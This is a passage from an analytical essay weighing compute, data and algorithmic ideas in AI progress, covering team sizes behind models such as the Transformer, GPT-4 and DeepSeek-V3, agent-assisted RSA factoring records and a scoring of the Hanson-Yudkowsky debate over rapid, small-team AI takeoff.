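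*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found a similar contrast. At the frontier, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry contributed a 7.5-fold gain. But the compute needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by up to 8,000-fold. Some companies also needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to get the same result, so a talented team can still gain a lot from methods its rivals lack.

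Epoch AI's own best guess of 10-fold a year covers all stages of training, but its author says it could easily change, and he doubts that algorithms alone could explain it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10-fold a year would imply a millionfold gain between two rather similar designs. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements were both important, but he isn't sure that even together they explain it all.

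He relies on Millidge (2025), *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, for the case that data mattered most. Developers spent billions of dollars moving from raw web pages to text they had filtered, rewritten or generated for the tasks they cared about. But Millidge thought algorithms were starting to matter more by 2025, as reinforcement learning began to work well on language models.

In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested how much algorithms and data each contributed. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small networks on different combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed 12-fold compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. These runs used about thirty thousand times less compute than GPT-3's training, and Patel and Han suspect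 that careful filtering helps small networks more than large ones.

Byrnes, the modern defender of the basement scenario, goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have added less than a 10-fold gain in total. He attributes the rest to better data, distillation, support for longer texts, and engineering that uses more of each chip's capacity. He argues that gains from that engineering are limited, because a chip can't do more than 100% of its rated work.

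This conflicts with the view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that better methods were worth about 4-fold a year. Byrnes suspects that some of those gains are counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' rated speed, then buys more chips and falls to 40% because communication between them is too slow. Its engineers then find a way to get back to 60%. Their work takes ingenuity, but counting it as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain while also counting all the new chips at their full rated speed counts the same improvement twice. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and Amodei has seen results that no outsider has. Even so, 4-fold a year for seven years would be about 16,000-fold, and no public experiment on Transformers has shown a gain close to that.

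As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He guesses that 6-fold came from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data, choosing the numbers to fit the total. Only the learning methods and data reduce the FLOP needed, by 40-fold together. If the same reduction applied to GPT-3, the supercomputer Blue Gene/L could have trained it in about seven months, compared with the twelve days calculated from a threefold reduction each year.

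### What FLOP savings leave out

All these estimates treat a new method as a way to get an old result with less compute, but some methods produced new results. Training on human feedback, for example, made GPT-3 much more useful without making it larger. Practice on problems with checkable answers later produced models that work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though such models cost more to run.

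These may be the best cases for the view that ideas matter. But they too seem to need a capable network to start from, because in reinforcement learning a network that almost never gets a right answer has very little to learn from. Forethought thinks such methods probably depend on scale as well, but admits that nobody has measured this properly.

### What the best ideas were worth to a small team

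The small-team model was partly right about insights. If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, a couple of changes contributed more than all the small refinements combined. That is close to Yudkowsky's suggestion that "one or two" architectural features might be decisive, and it doesn't fit the view that progress came steadily from thousands of small improvements.

But those insights did not make up for a lack of computing power. In the worked example, the Transformer would have been worth about nine PCs to a small team in 2000, while twenty years later it made possible a model that an LSTM could hardly have matched at any price. Patel and Han point out that many of the smaller refinements saved little compute but kept very large training runs from breaking down. Those refinements don't help anyone who can't afford such a run.

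Large compute budgets also made the ideas easier to find. Kaplan and colleagues' mistake made almost no difference to performance at 10^20 FLOP, so a small team had little reason to look for it and little chance of seeing it. Forethought argues that scale makes the Transformer easier to discover too, because at the scale of 2026 even a badly built one would beat the best LSTM so easily that somebody would be bound to notice.

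A reasonable objection is that researchers looked for methods that made good use of more computers because their industry kept buying them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales, but raises the possibility that people would have found better small-scale methods if compute had stopped growing. The experiments can't rule this out, because they only test methods that somebody has invented. Moravec's history offers a rough comparison. The computing power behind a typical AI program hardly grew for thirty years, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that suited small machines. They didn't find a general one, though far fewer people were looking.

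Byrnes draws almost the opposite lesson from the same record. He argues that if a few changes account for most of the progress, people get close to the best a given approach can do quite quickly, without thousands of person-years of refinement. A small team that discovered a new approach to AI might then make all the easy improvements before anyone else caught up. This would favour a small team only if the new approach needed little compute and little human data, as Byrnes expects. Language models needed enormous amounts of both, so we can't judge that expectation from their history.

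## Did small teams make the decisive advances?

The small-team model needs one group to have the idea, build the system and keep the lead. Small groups came up with most of the ideas behind modern AI, but since about 2020 the leading systems have taken hundreds or thousands of people to build, and the leading developer has rarely stayed ahead for more than a year.

### Who had the ideas

AlexNet is the closest match in the record to the small-team model. Krizhevsky trained it on two gaming graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. His only co-authors were Sutskever, a fellow student, and Hinton, their supervisor. A university lab with public research grants supported them. Within six months of the ImageNet contest, Google paid $44 million for the company the three had formed.

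Attention, the mechanism that lets a Transformer use any earlier word directly, also came from three people. Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern at the University of Montreal, published it in 2014 with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, as an addition to an older type of translation network. Three years later, eight people working at Google removed the older network and kept the attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) lists each person's contribution in a footnote. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed the change, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer designed the form of attention they used. The other four wrote much of the software and tested "countless model variants".

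The largest model in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors (GPUs), or 672 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1,350, which a student could have paid. The paper doesn't report the cost of the many variants the team tried, which was surely far higher. A small team in the year 2000 could not have done even the final run, because its 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP would have taken a good PC of that year more than 700 years.

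The eight could also build on shared techniques that worked, which AI researchers in 2000 mostly lacked. They took attention from Montreal, a way of training deep networks from Microsoft, and two techniques from Toronto, one for keeping training stable and one for avoiding memorisation. Yudkowsky's basement team was also supposed to add its insights to published work, so this reliance alone doesn't count against him. But other people had done much more of the job than he seems to have expected.

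Some later ideas were simple to state but expensive to find. The Chinchilla correction was to train a smaller network on more text, and DeepMind's 22 authors trained more than 400 networks to establish it. Shazeer was the sole author of the 2019 paper that introduced multi-query attention, a way of saving memory. According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its value became clear only as models grew.

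Josephson, who manages AI research at the University of Chicago, thinks this is typical of the largest advances. His group added several well-known improvements to a small version of GPT-2. The three that helped at that size had a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. He estimates that the Transformer's gain at large scale is 10 to 50. He concludes that having a lot of computing power helps organisations with research as well as training. Tom Davidson, a researcher he quotes, objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end GPUs.

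The Transformer is an awkward example for Josephson, because its inventors needed just eight GPUs to show that it was better at translation. But with so few, they could not show that the same design would one day write essays and computer programs.

### Team size in the rest of science

Many new ideas in AI come from small groups, as they do in other fields. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The roughly 5 million patents came from the US patent office and the 16 million software projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Small Teams Disrupt*, Wu's page on the study.

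They wanted to know whether later work treated a paper as a new starting point or as one more step along an existing path. The disruption score they used, which AcaWiki's *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* also sets out, sorts later papers by what they cite:

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n_j the number that cite both, and n_k the number that cite only its references. If these counts are 50, 20 and 30, then D = (50 − 20) / (50 + 20 + 30) = 0.3. A score of 1 means that all of these later papers cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 means that they all cite both.

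On average, D fell as teams grew. Large teams tended to build on recent, popular work and got attention quickly, while small teams drew on older and more obscure work and waited longer for recognition, if it came. The same people tended to produce less disruptive work when they moved to larger teams, so a preference among original people for working alone doesn't fully explain the pattern. The effect appears even between one and ten people, according to The Conversation. It quotes John Walsh, who studies the sociology of science and attributes the effect to small teams being freer to take risks because less money and fewer careers depend on them.

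However, a long reference list can lower a paper's D score without the paper being any less original, because later authors are more likely to cite one of its references too. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli reanalysed the relationship between team size and D with this problem in mind. They found that team size had a very small effect, which reversed at around eight authors. Citations also show which work researchers credit, which may differ from the work they needed.

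I therefore give the study modest weight. It suggests that the small-team origins of AlexNet and attention were normal, but it offers little help in betting on a particular small team. James Evans, one of its authors, told UChicago News that funders should act like venture capitalists and back many separate efforts, because "most things are going to fail". On that view, Novamente and Numenta were reasonable bets even though each was likely to fail.

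### Who built the leading systems

For a few years small teams built the leading language models too. Four people wrote the paper on GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and trained it for a month on eight GPUs. The table lists the credits for models from GPT-1 onward. Where it converts GPU-hours to dollars, it uses $2 per hour for every chip, although later chips are much faster.

| System | Year | People credited | Training cost |
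|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 | 672 GPU-hours, about $1,350 |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 4 | About 5,800 GPU-hours, about $12,000 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 6 | About $43,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | Roughly $5 million, by outside estimates |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | More than 250 | More than $100 million, according to OpenAI's chief executive |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | More than 500 | 30.84 million GPU-hours, about $62 million |
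| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | About 200 | 2.788 million GPU-hours, about $5.6 million |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 2025 | More than 3,000 | Not published |

Part of this growth comes from a change in who gets credit. The GPT-1 paper lists only its authors, while the GPT-4 report also thanks people for legal work, pricing and communications. A defender of small teams could add that the core work may still involve few people. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, but its notes credit only four of them with running the experiments for the main stage of training.

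By GPT-4, though, even the technical credits list many dozens of people. Their headings include "hardware correctness" and "training run babysitting", jobs that hardly exist when a model trains on eight GPUs in one machine. With thousands of GPUs, some are always failing, and an unnoticed fault can spoil weeks of work.

The companies' budgets grew even faster than their credit lists. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related facilities from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This spending covered both training models and running them for customers. In *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), the computer scientist Colin Raffel cites leaked OpenAI documents that suggest training costs of about $10 billion.

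### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have avoided the need for such budgets. Its new model scored about as well as that year's leading American models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a range of tests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the whole training run at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had modified to satisfy American export rules. Josephson points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 31 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100.

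Most of that elevenfold difference comes from DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design. The network contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and for each token a router scores them and selects only the few with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, while Llama uses all of its 405 billion. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so training Llama took roughly 405 / 37, or 11, times as many FLOP.

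A router tends to send tokens to a few experts and leave the rest idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, which makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After each training step, they lowered the bonus for experts that had received too many tokens and raised it for those that had received too few. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and had the chips exchange data while calculating.

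Most of this built on earlier work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the approach to a Google translation system from 2020 and to Mixtral, a French model from January 2024, the same month DeepSeek published its own version. DeepSeek then tested the main parts of the design in an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.

The $5.6 million excludes the cost of that earlier work, since the report's figure leaves out previous research and trial runs on "architectures, algorithms, or data". It covers renting the 2,048 GPUs rather than buying them, which would have cost about $60 million at around $30,000 each. It also omits salaries and the cost of training another DeepSeek model, from the R1 series, whose reasoning DeepSeek-V3 learned to imitate. The final training stage, which included this distillation, took only 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000. High-Flyer,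 the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had been buying AI chips by the thousand for years.

DeepSeek is good evidence that a talented group can get by with about a tenth of a richer rival's computing power, at least when following that rival. Its 200 or so contributors were a small team only by Meta's or Google's standards. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its final training run still used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times as much as GPT-3's.

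### How long a lead lasted

Rivals copied AlexNet within a year. Most of the leading entries in the 2013 ImageNet contest used the same kind of network, and the winner's error rate was below 12%, compared with AlexNet's 15.3%. The Transformer helped Google's competitors almost as quickly. OpenAI built GPT-1 on it a year after the paper appeared, and by 2023 all eight authors had left Google, most of them to start or join new companies.

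Large language models took longer to copy at first because few organisations could pay for them. Huawei and the South Korean company Naver announced models of about GPT-3's size within roughly a year of GPT-3's release, but Meta took two years to release one whose parameters researchers could download. By then several researchers who had worked on GPT-3 had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched or beat GPT-4 on many tests in March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release.

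Secrecy did not help much either. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, and kept the training method and the model's full reasoning private. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, and published its method.

The lead changes often on Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many tests into one score. Google took the record from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI regained it 16 days later with o3. Globaia, which runs a dashboard on the same data, counts 12 changes of leader since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about one every four months. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so a company could have a longer lead with a model it has kept private.

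In 2025 Epoch AI found that hobbyists could match the performance of the best models on consumer hardware within a year. According to the fuller account reproduced by Longterm Wiki, one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers may tune small models for the tests used, so the lag in real work is probably somewhat longer. Still, Raffel cites many reports from 2026 that models on modest home computers were approaching the best late-2025 models in usefulness for programming. People who rent computing power have benefited too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given test score has fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

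The programmers of 2000 were right that an ordinary computer could one day hold a very capable program. But companies with large clusters trained these models that people now download, and training one from scratch on the same card would take a home user centuries.

### One person with AI agents

If small teams are held back by a shortage of skilled people, AI agents may make up for it. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task by itself, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. Two records from September 2026 show what one person could do with a group of agents.

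Both records are for factoring. RSA encryption uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. In 1994 some 600 volunteers helped factor a 129-digit number from an earlier challenge, mostly by contributing their computers. A team of six academics held the record before 2026, for an 829-bit number they factored in 2020. They used several computer clusters and a free program called CADO-NFS, according to SciTechDaily.

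Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition broke that record on 3 September by factoring an 862-bit number. He used the same free program and algorithm as the academics, but had the company's Devin agents help rewrite the slow parts for GPUs, tune the settings and organise the work. kjfriedo's news item *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that these changes made the longest stage, a search for billions of useful numerical relations, about ten times cheaper than in the best published effort. The calculation took two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000.

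Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in *RSA-896* (2026) that he had factored an 896-bit number with Claude, and posted the two primes on his website. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. At the price per GPU-day in Lu's estimate, that would be worth around $900,000. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis used GPUs that were otherwise idle. For a company that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing, $900,000 is about a hundredth of one per cent of that quarterly spending.

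In these cases, one person did the work of about six specialists, which is impressive but well short of replacing hundreds. Factoring also suits agents unusually well. The algorithm already existed, so nobody had to supply a missing idea. Gains in speed are easy to measure, and anyone can check the answer with a single multiplication.

Both men had access to substantial hardware because of where they worked. Cognition had raised more than $1 billion that May, according to Turing Post. With the same agents but only one of those GPUs at home, Lu would have needed more than thirteen years.

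## Who predicted better, Yudkowsky or Hanson?

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about hardware, data, ideas and team size before most of the evidence came in. In 2023 a pseudonymous writer compared what each man wrote with what had happened and gave Hanson a modest lead. Three years later, Hanson still looks better on computing power and on how advances spread, while Yudkowsky looks better on Cyc and on whether AI would arrive before copies of human brains.

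The argument began in November 2008 in posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these with a transcript of the Jane Street debate and some later papers. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its own tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He then asked why Douglas Engelbart, who proposed such a cycle for computer tools in 1962, hadn't managed something similar. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and the clickable links later used on the web. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool also needs many small insights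 from the people who build and use it.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's cycle was too weak. He thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output makes it better at producing more, and that this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson listed things that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. For example, information leaks and shared standards narrow the gap, while designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen it. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it, so much of their dispute was about what AI would be like.

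1a3orn (2023), in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, searched the book for predictions that later events had tested, and compared how much the future would have surprised each man's readers.

| Question | Yudkowsky (page) | Hanson (page) | Verdict of 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | No, it knows nothing about the real world (228) | Yes, serious projects would want its facts (226) | Yudkowsky |
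| AI or brain emulation first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin (26) | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AIs exchange what they have learned? | With great difficulty (278, 280) | Easily, once designs converge (339–340) | Hanson |
| Do improvements spread between projects? | Mostly not, though chess programs had shared techniques (663) | Yes | Hanson |
| Algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms; a desktop from 2008 or even 1996 could run a human-level mind (257) | Cheaper hardware lets people use old methods "more vigorously" (497) | Hanson |
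| How much does accumulated human knowledge matter? | Less than the right architecture (448) | A great deal (449) | Unclear, perhaps slightly Hanson |
| How many insights are missing? | "About ten" (445), or one or two important ones (450) | Tools in general need "thousands of small insights" (10) | Hanson, on one reading |

### Cyc and brain emulation

Yudkowsky proposed testing any supposed AI by replacing all the English names in its memory with random labels and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before. Cyc could still check some simple logic, and perhaps it understood the word "four", but its facts about engineers or apples would have no meaning. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. Cyc still had customers in 2023, and people can audit its reasoning more easily than a neural network's. But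 the leading AI systems of 2026 don't need it, and Yudkowsky clearly deserves this point.

His reason for it has held up less well. Language models receive only arbitrary numbers in place of words, and renumbering the vocabulary before training would not change what they learn. Given enough text, they learned translation and programming from the patterns among those numbers alone.

A brain emulation would be a detailed scan of a human brain, run as a program. Nobody has made one, but AI has advanced a long way. 1a3orn gives this difference little weight because both men were very unsure about dates. Yudkowsky said, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either".

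Hanson later committed himself further. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, in 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away and saw no sign that the then-current boom differed from earlier ones. That forecast could still prove right, but progress since 2020 makes a century look far too long. The forecast came too late to count in a scoring of the debate, though including it would make the overall result closer.

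### Do advances spread?

In 2008 every general AI project had its own design, and Yudkowsky doubted that any two could share what they knew. He thought even two AIs of the same design would form separate concepts of an apple if they first encountered one independently, and would then build further thoughts on those concepts. He expected sharing to get harder as AIs became more sophisticated. Hanson thought the variety of designs was typical of a young technology and would shrink as people found out what worked. Hanson was right that it would shrink, since most leading systems are now versions of the Transformer.

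1a3orn is too confident that the knowledge itself moves easily. Comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* point out that nobody can simply combine two language models that have each learned a different fact. Averaging their parameters can work, but only if both networks started from the same parameter values and shared their early training. Otherwise the networks store the same concept in different places, much as in Yudkowsky's apple example, and averaging scrambles both.

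Yudkowsky was largely right that the internals of different AIs are incompatible, but he used this to argue that gains would stay within one project, and mostly they haven't. Developers got around the incompatibility with distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

Better methods have spread even more easily, and this is Hanson's clearest success. Rivals soon copied both AlexNet and the Transformer. A commenter thought 1a3orn had misread Yudkowsky here, and Yudkowsky was indeed writing about changes an AI makes to its own code. He also made his claim conditional on AI designs being as incompatible as they were in 2008, but that condition failed in the way Hanson had predicted.

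### Algorithms and computing power

Yudkowsky ranked the quality of minds first, then their size and speed, then their number (601). He didn't expect a large agency to build the first AI on huge amounts of hardware, but he couldn't rule it out (628). 1a3orn argues that anyone who believed him would have been extremely surprised by the years from 2012 to 2020, when the computing power used for training doubled about every six months. Developments since 2020 have strengthened that argument.

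The claim about desktops is harder to judge. A commenter defended it by pointing out that a laptop can run a language model once a data centre has trained it. 1a3orn replied that the models that fit on a laptop are much weaker than the best ones and don't keep learning, and that the laptops date from 2023.

The model they discussed, Meta's LLaMA 7B, has 7 billion parameters and so needs about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. A good desktop of 2008 could do a few times 10^10 FLOP per second, so it might have produced a token or two each second, though the model would barely have fit in its memory. A desktop of 1996, at around 10^8 FLOP per second, would have needed more than two minutes per token and had roughly a hundredth of the necessary memory. It is therefore just about plausible that a 2008 machine could have run a modest language model. But Yudkowsky was talking about a mind about as smart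 as a human's, and LLaMA 7B is far less capable than that.

Another commenter thought that sending modern AI papers back to 2008 without the chips would lead to more progress than sending the chips without the papers. The papers would have helped, but mainly people with a supercomputer, since even with 2026 methods, Blue Gene/L would have needed weeks or months to train a model like GPT-3.

In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky attributed the role of hardware to "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". He may be right, but on that explanation no amount of spending on data centres could count against him. Someone in 2008 forecasting the next fifteen years needed to know what researchers would actually do, given those limitations. 1a3orn also finds it odd that Yudkowsky later called for an international ban on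 large clusters of AI chips, since such a ban would push researchers towards better algorithms.

### AlphaGo Zero and human knowledge

Yudkowsky has argued hardest from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a program could not have discarded centuries of accumulated human skill and played better if that skill were as great a barrier as Hanson thought. He also saw a single lab pulling far ahead with a simple design, and suggested that others couldn't copy it because they lacked Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise. Go programs had also gone from weaker than professionals to far stronger in about two years without rewriting themselves. He admitted that even he had lost money betting against AlphaGo.

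DeepMind's lead was short. In May 2018, about seven months after the company published AlphaGo Zero, Facebook released a program that used the same method and had won all 14 of its games against top professionals.

Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much knowledge. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he added that one big advance shouldn't change anyone's estimate of AI progress much, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change the estimated distribution of earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. This is a fair point about a single case, but a theory compatible with any single case needs to be tested some other way.

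1a3orn leaves this question undecided, but leans towards Hanson if language models matter more for general AI than game-playing programs do. Google's report on its PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for the data, more than for the architecture, which is one sign of how much language models depend on human writing. 1a3orn also says that programs needed human examples to get started in two video games, StarCraft II and Dota 2. This is true of StarCraft II, but OpenAI's Dota 2 program started from random play, with some rules and rewards that its programmers had written.

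Hanson expected AI progress to be slow and shared because AI would need what people had already learned. He was right about the need, since every broadly capable system built by 2026 had first trained on human writing. But it held AI back much less than he expected. Yudkowsky asked in 2017 why an AI with the right architecture couldn't absorb such knowledge quickly, and single training runs now do roughly that.

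### A few insights or thousands?

In 2023, 1a3orn gave Hanson this point based mostly on impressions. 1a3orn cites an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter objected that the main difference was much more computing power, plus the engineering needed to use it.

Better evidence now gives Yudkowsky more support. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain at large budgets to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. But Hanson had written that insights probably follow "something like a power law" (144), with many small ones and a few large ones. Two very large insights and hundreds of small ones fit that description, and also fit Yudkowsky's "about ten" reasonably well, so this question hardly separates the two views.

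### Did Yudkowsky predict GPT-3?

Yudkowsky told Ngo that things like GPT-3 had proved him right, because Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many specific domains. He recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet can still design cars.

1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and didn't find that argument. In a related argument in the book, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI with humanlike ability in biology research would need a whole mind that could also learn many other jobs. He compared building such an AI for a single job to having a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers. So he did predict that capable AI would be general, but he didn't clearly predict in the book that a simple design would be enough.

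Yudkowsky told Ngo that GPT-3 had a simpler design, and generalized more, than the complex systems he had described to Hanson. On that account, he was right that AI would move toward simplicity and generality but underestimated how far. He has also said he was unpleasantly surprised by how fast such systems improve with more computing power. The same systems therefore provide some of the evidence that he was wrong about hardware and right about generality.

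It is also uncertain whether Hanson denied that something like GPT-3 was possible. One commenter thinks his admiration for Cyc implies that deep learning, the training of large many-layered networks, couldn't work. He had endorsed Lenat's case for coding knowledge by hand. Yet by 2011 he was citing Peter Norvig on "massive data beating elegant theories" (497), which is much closer to how language models work. He seems to have expected data to improve many specialised tools and to have missed that it could produce a single general one.

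### Critics and defenders

Ben Garfinkel's 2022 critique *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which also covered Yudkowsky's early plans, reaches much the same view of the debate as 1a3orn. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky was too influenced by the AI of the time, when people improved programs by writing code rather than by training them. He also finds the arguments for the basement scenario too weak for such an extreme conclusion. Even if the genome shows that a short program can produce a mind, that program could still need enormous computing power to run or train, and hardware would then be the obstacle.

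The most extreme number in the critique, twenty orders of magnitude of economic growth in about a week, comes from Hanson's suggestion about what the scenario implied. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology (400). He imagined that reaching a critical point would take some years of work and that a rapid rise would follow. Garfinkel quotes this reply in a footnote and considers the forecast extreme even with much smaller numbers. The forecast remains untested because no AI has reached such a point.

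Garfinkel concedes that Hanson was wrong about Cyc. Yudkowsky's defenders objected to the use of only unfavourable examples and to the complaint that he never acknowledged his mistakes. He had publicly disowned his early forecasts, and he still believes most of what he told Hanson, so he could not sincerely apologise for it.

Yudkowsky has defended his early forecasts in an imaginary dialogue. He wrote that it was unreasonable to expect a teenager in 1999 to give probability ranges when almost nobody else did. He also saw some merit in having been plainly wrong, because he could notice the error, while a wide, respectable range built on the same bad reasoning would have hidden it. This is a good defence of naming dates, but it doesn't explain why he was so confident about hardware in 2008.

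Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has often argued with Yudkowsky, thought the small-group scenario looked even less likely than it had at the time of the debate. AI projects had grown to billions of dollars, and giant projects were producing more and more of the important results. He wrote that the question now was whether a company worth $10 trillion could grow explosively to $300 trillion, which he considered completely different from nine people taking over the world. Christiano doesn't say that the scenario has failed, and a prediction about how the first general AI will arrive can't be settled until one does.

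### Hanson's argument from citations

Since the debate, Hanson has looked for evidence that doesn't depend on picking examples. In *How Different AGI Software*, he accepts that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a big advance, but says that most of the value in innovation comes from many small ones. If AI is like other technologies in this respect, one team is unlikely to find something that puts it far ahead.

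Hanson proposed to check this by counting citations. If AI research came in unusually large lumps, its citations should be unusually uneven. To compare fields, each paper's citation count is divided by the average for its field and year. A paper with 200 citations in a field that averages 20 scores 10, and so does one with 50 in a field that averages 5. According to a study in *Science* that Hanson cites, these scores follow nearly the same curve in most fields, with a few papers far above the rest. He expected that AI's citations weren't unusually uneven, though he gave no figures for AI.

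Hanson noticed a weakness in the test. Researchers may cite the best paper of the year about equally often whether it is slightly better than the next one or vastly better. If so, the curve would look the same in every field, however uneven the advances were. Hanson thought this unlikely. A reader gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, which depended on many improvements that produced no explosion individually but together produced one equal to 22,000 tons of TNT. It is also unclear how uneven advances would have to be to support Yudkowsky's scenario, since ordinary research already has rare, enormous successes and his scenario needs only one.

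In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson lists three rare things that would have to coincide: a very large jump, a technology that improves abilities broadly, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for a long time. A reader replied that the first two tend to go together, since an AI that could improve itself would also progress fast. If each had a one in ten chance and they were unrelated, all three would coincide once in a thousand cases, but if the first two always came together, it would be once in a hundred. The best recent evidence for Hanson is about secrecy, since competitors soon caught up with OpenAI's unpublished methods.

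### How much can one debate show?

1a3orn sees the record as support for Hanson's method, which was to rely on ideas that had already made successful predictions, mostly from economics. Hanson was right that designs would converge and that improvements would spread, while Yudkowsky, who reasoned from the evolution of the brain, was wrong about computing power. But Hanson also backed Cyc and brain emulation, and Yudkowsky's reasoning about brains led him to expect general systems, so the record doesn't clearly favor either method.

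Hanson leads five to two if every lean counts as a win. Two equally good forecasters, each with an even chance on seven unrelated questions, would produce a result at least that lopsided about 45% of the time. But these questions are related, so one surprise could have reversed several answers at once. The success of large neural networks trained on human text settled most of them, and nearly everyone adopted the same kind of network, which settled the two about sharing.

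Yudkowsky says he predicted better than Hanson. Critics reply that the predictions are too vague to establish a track record, and a defender has answered that they then can't establish a bad one either. 1a3orn found it painful to extract clear predictions from 700 pages. A later reviewer of the scoring said that writing things readers will later take for correct predictions is a skill like astrology. People who read the same quotations still disagreed about who had won.

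## Was progress smooth or did it jump?

The small-team insight model predicts that AI will jump in ability without any unusual change in budgets or computing power, and that the world will change soon afterwards. The record looks different. Spending and computing power for AI have risen steeply but steadily. Measured ability has mostly risen steadily too, with a few real jumps, the largest in mathematics in 2026. Effects on the world economy have been gradual so far.

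Progress can be smooth by one measure and sudden by another. A steady rise in computing power can carry a program past a threshold where it suddenly becomes useful, and a sudden gain in ability can take years to change how people work.

### Counting jumps in years

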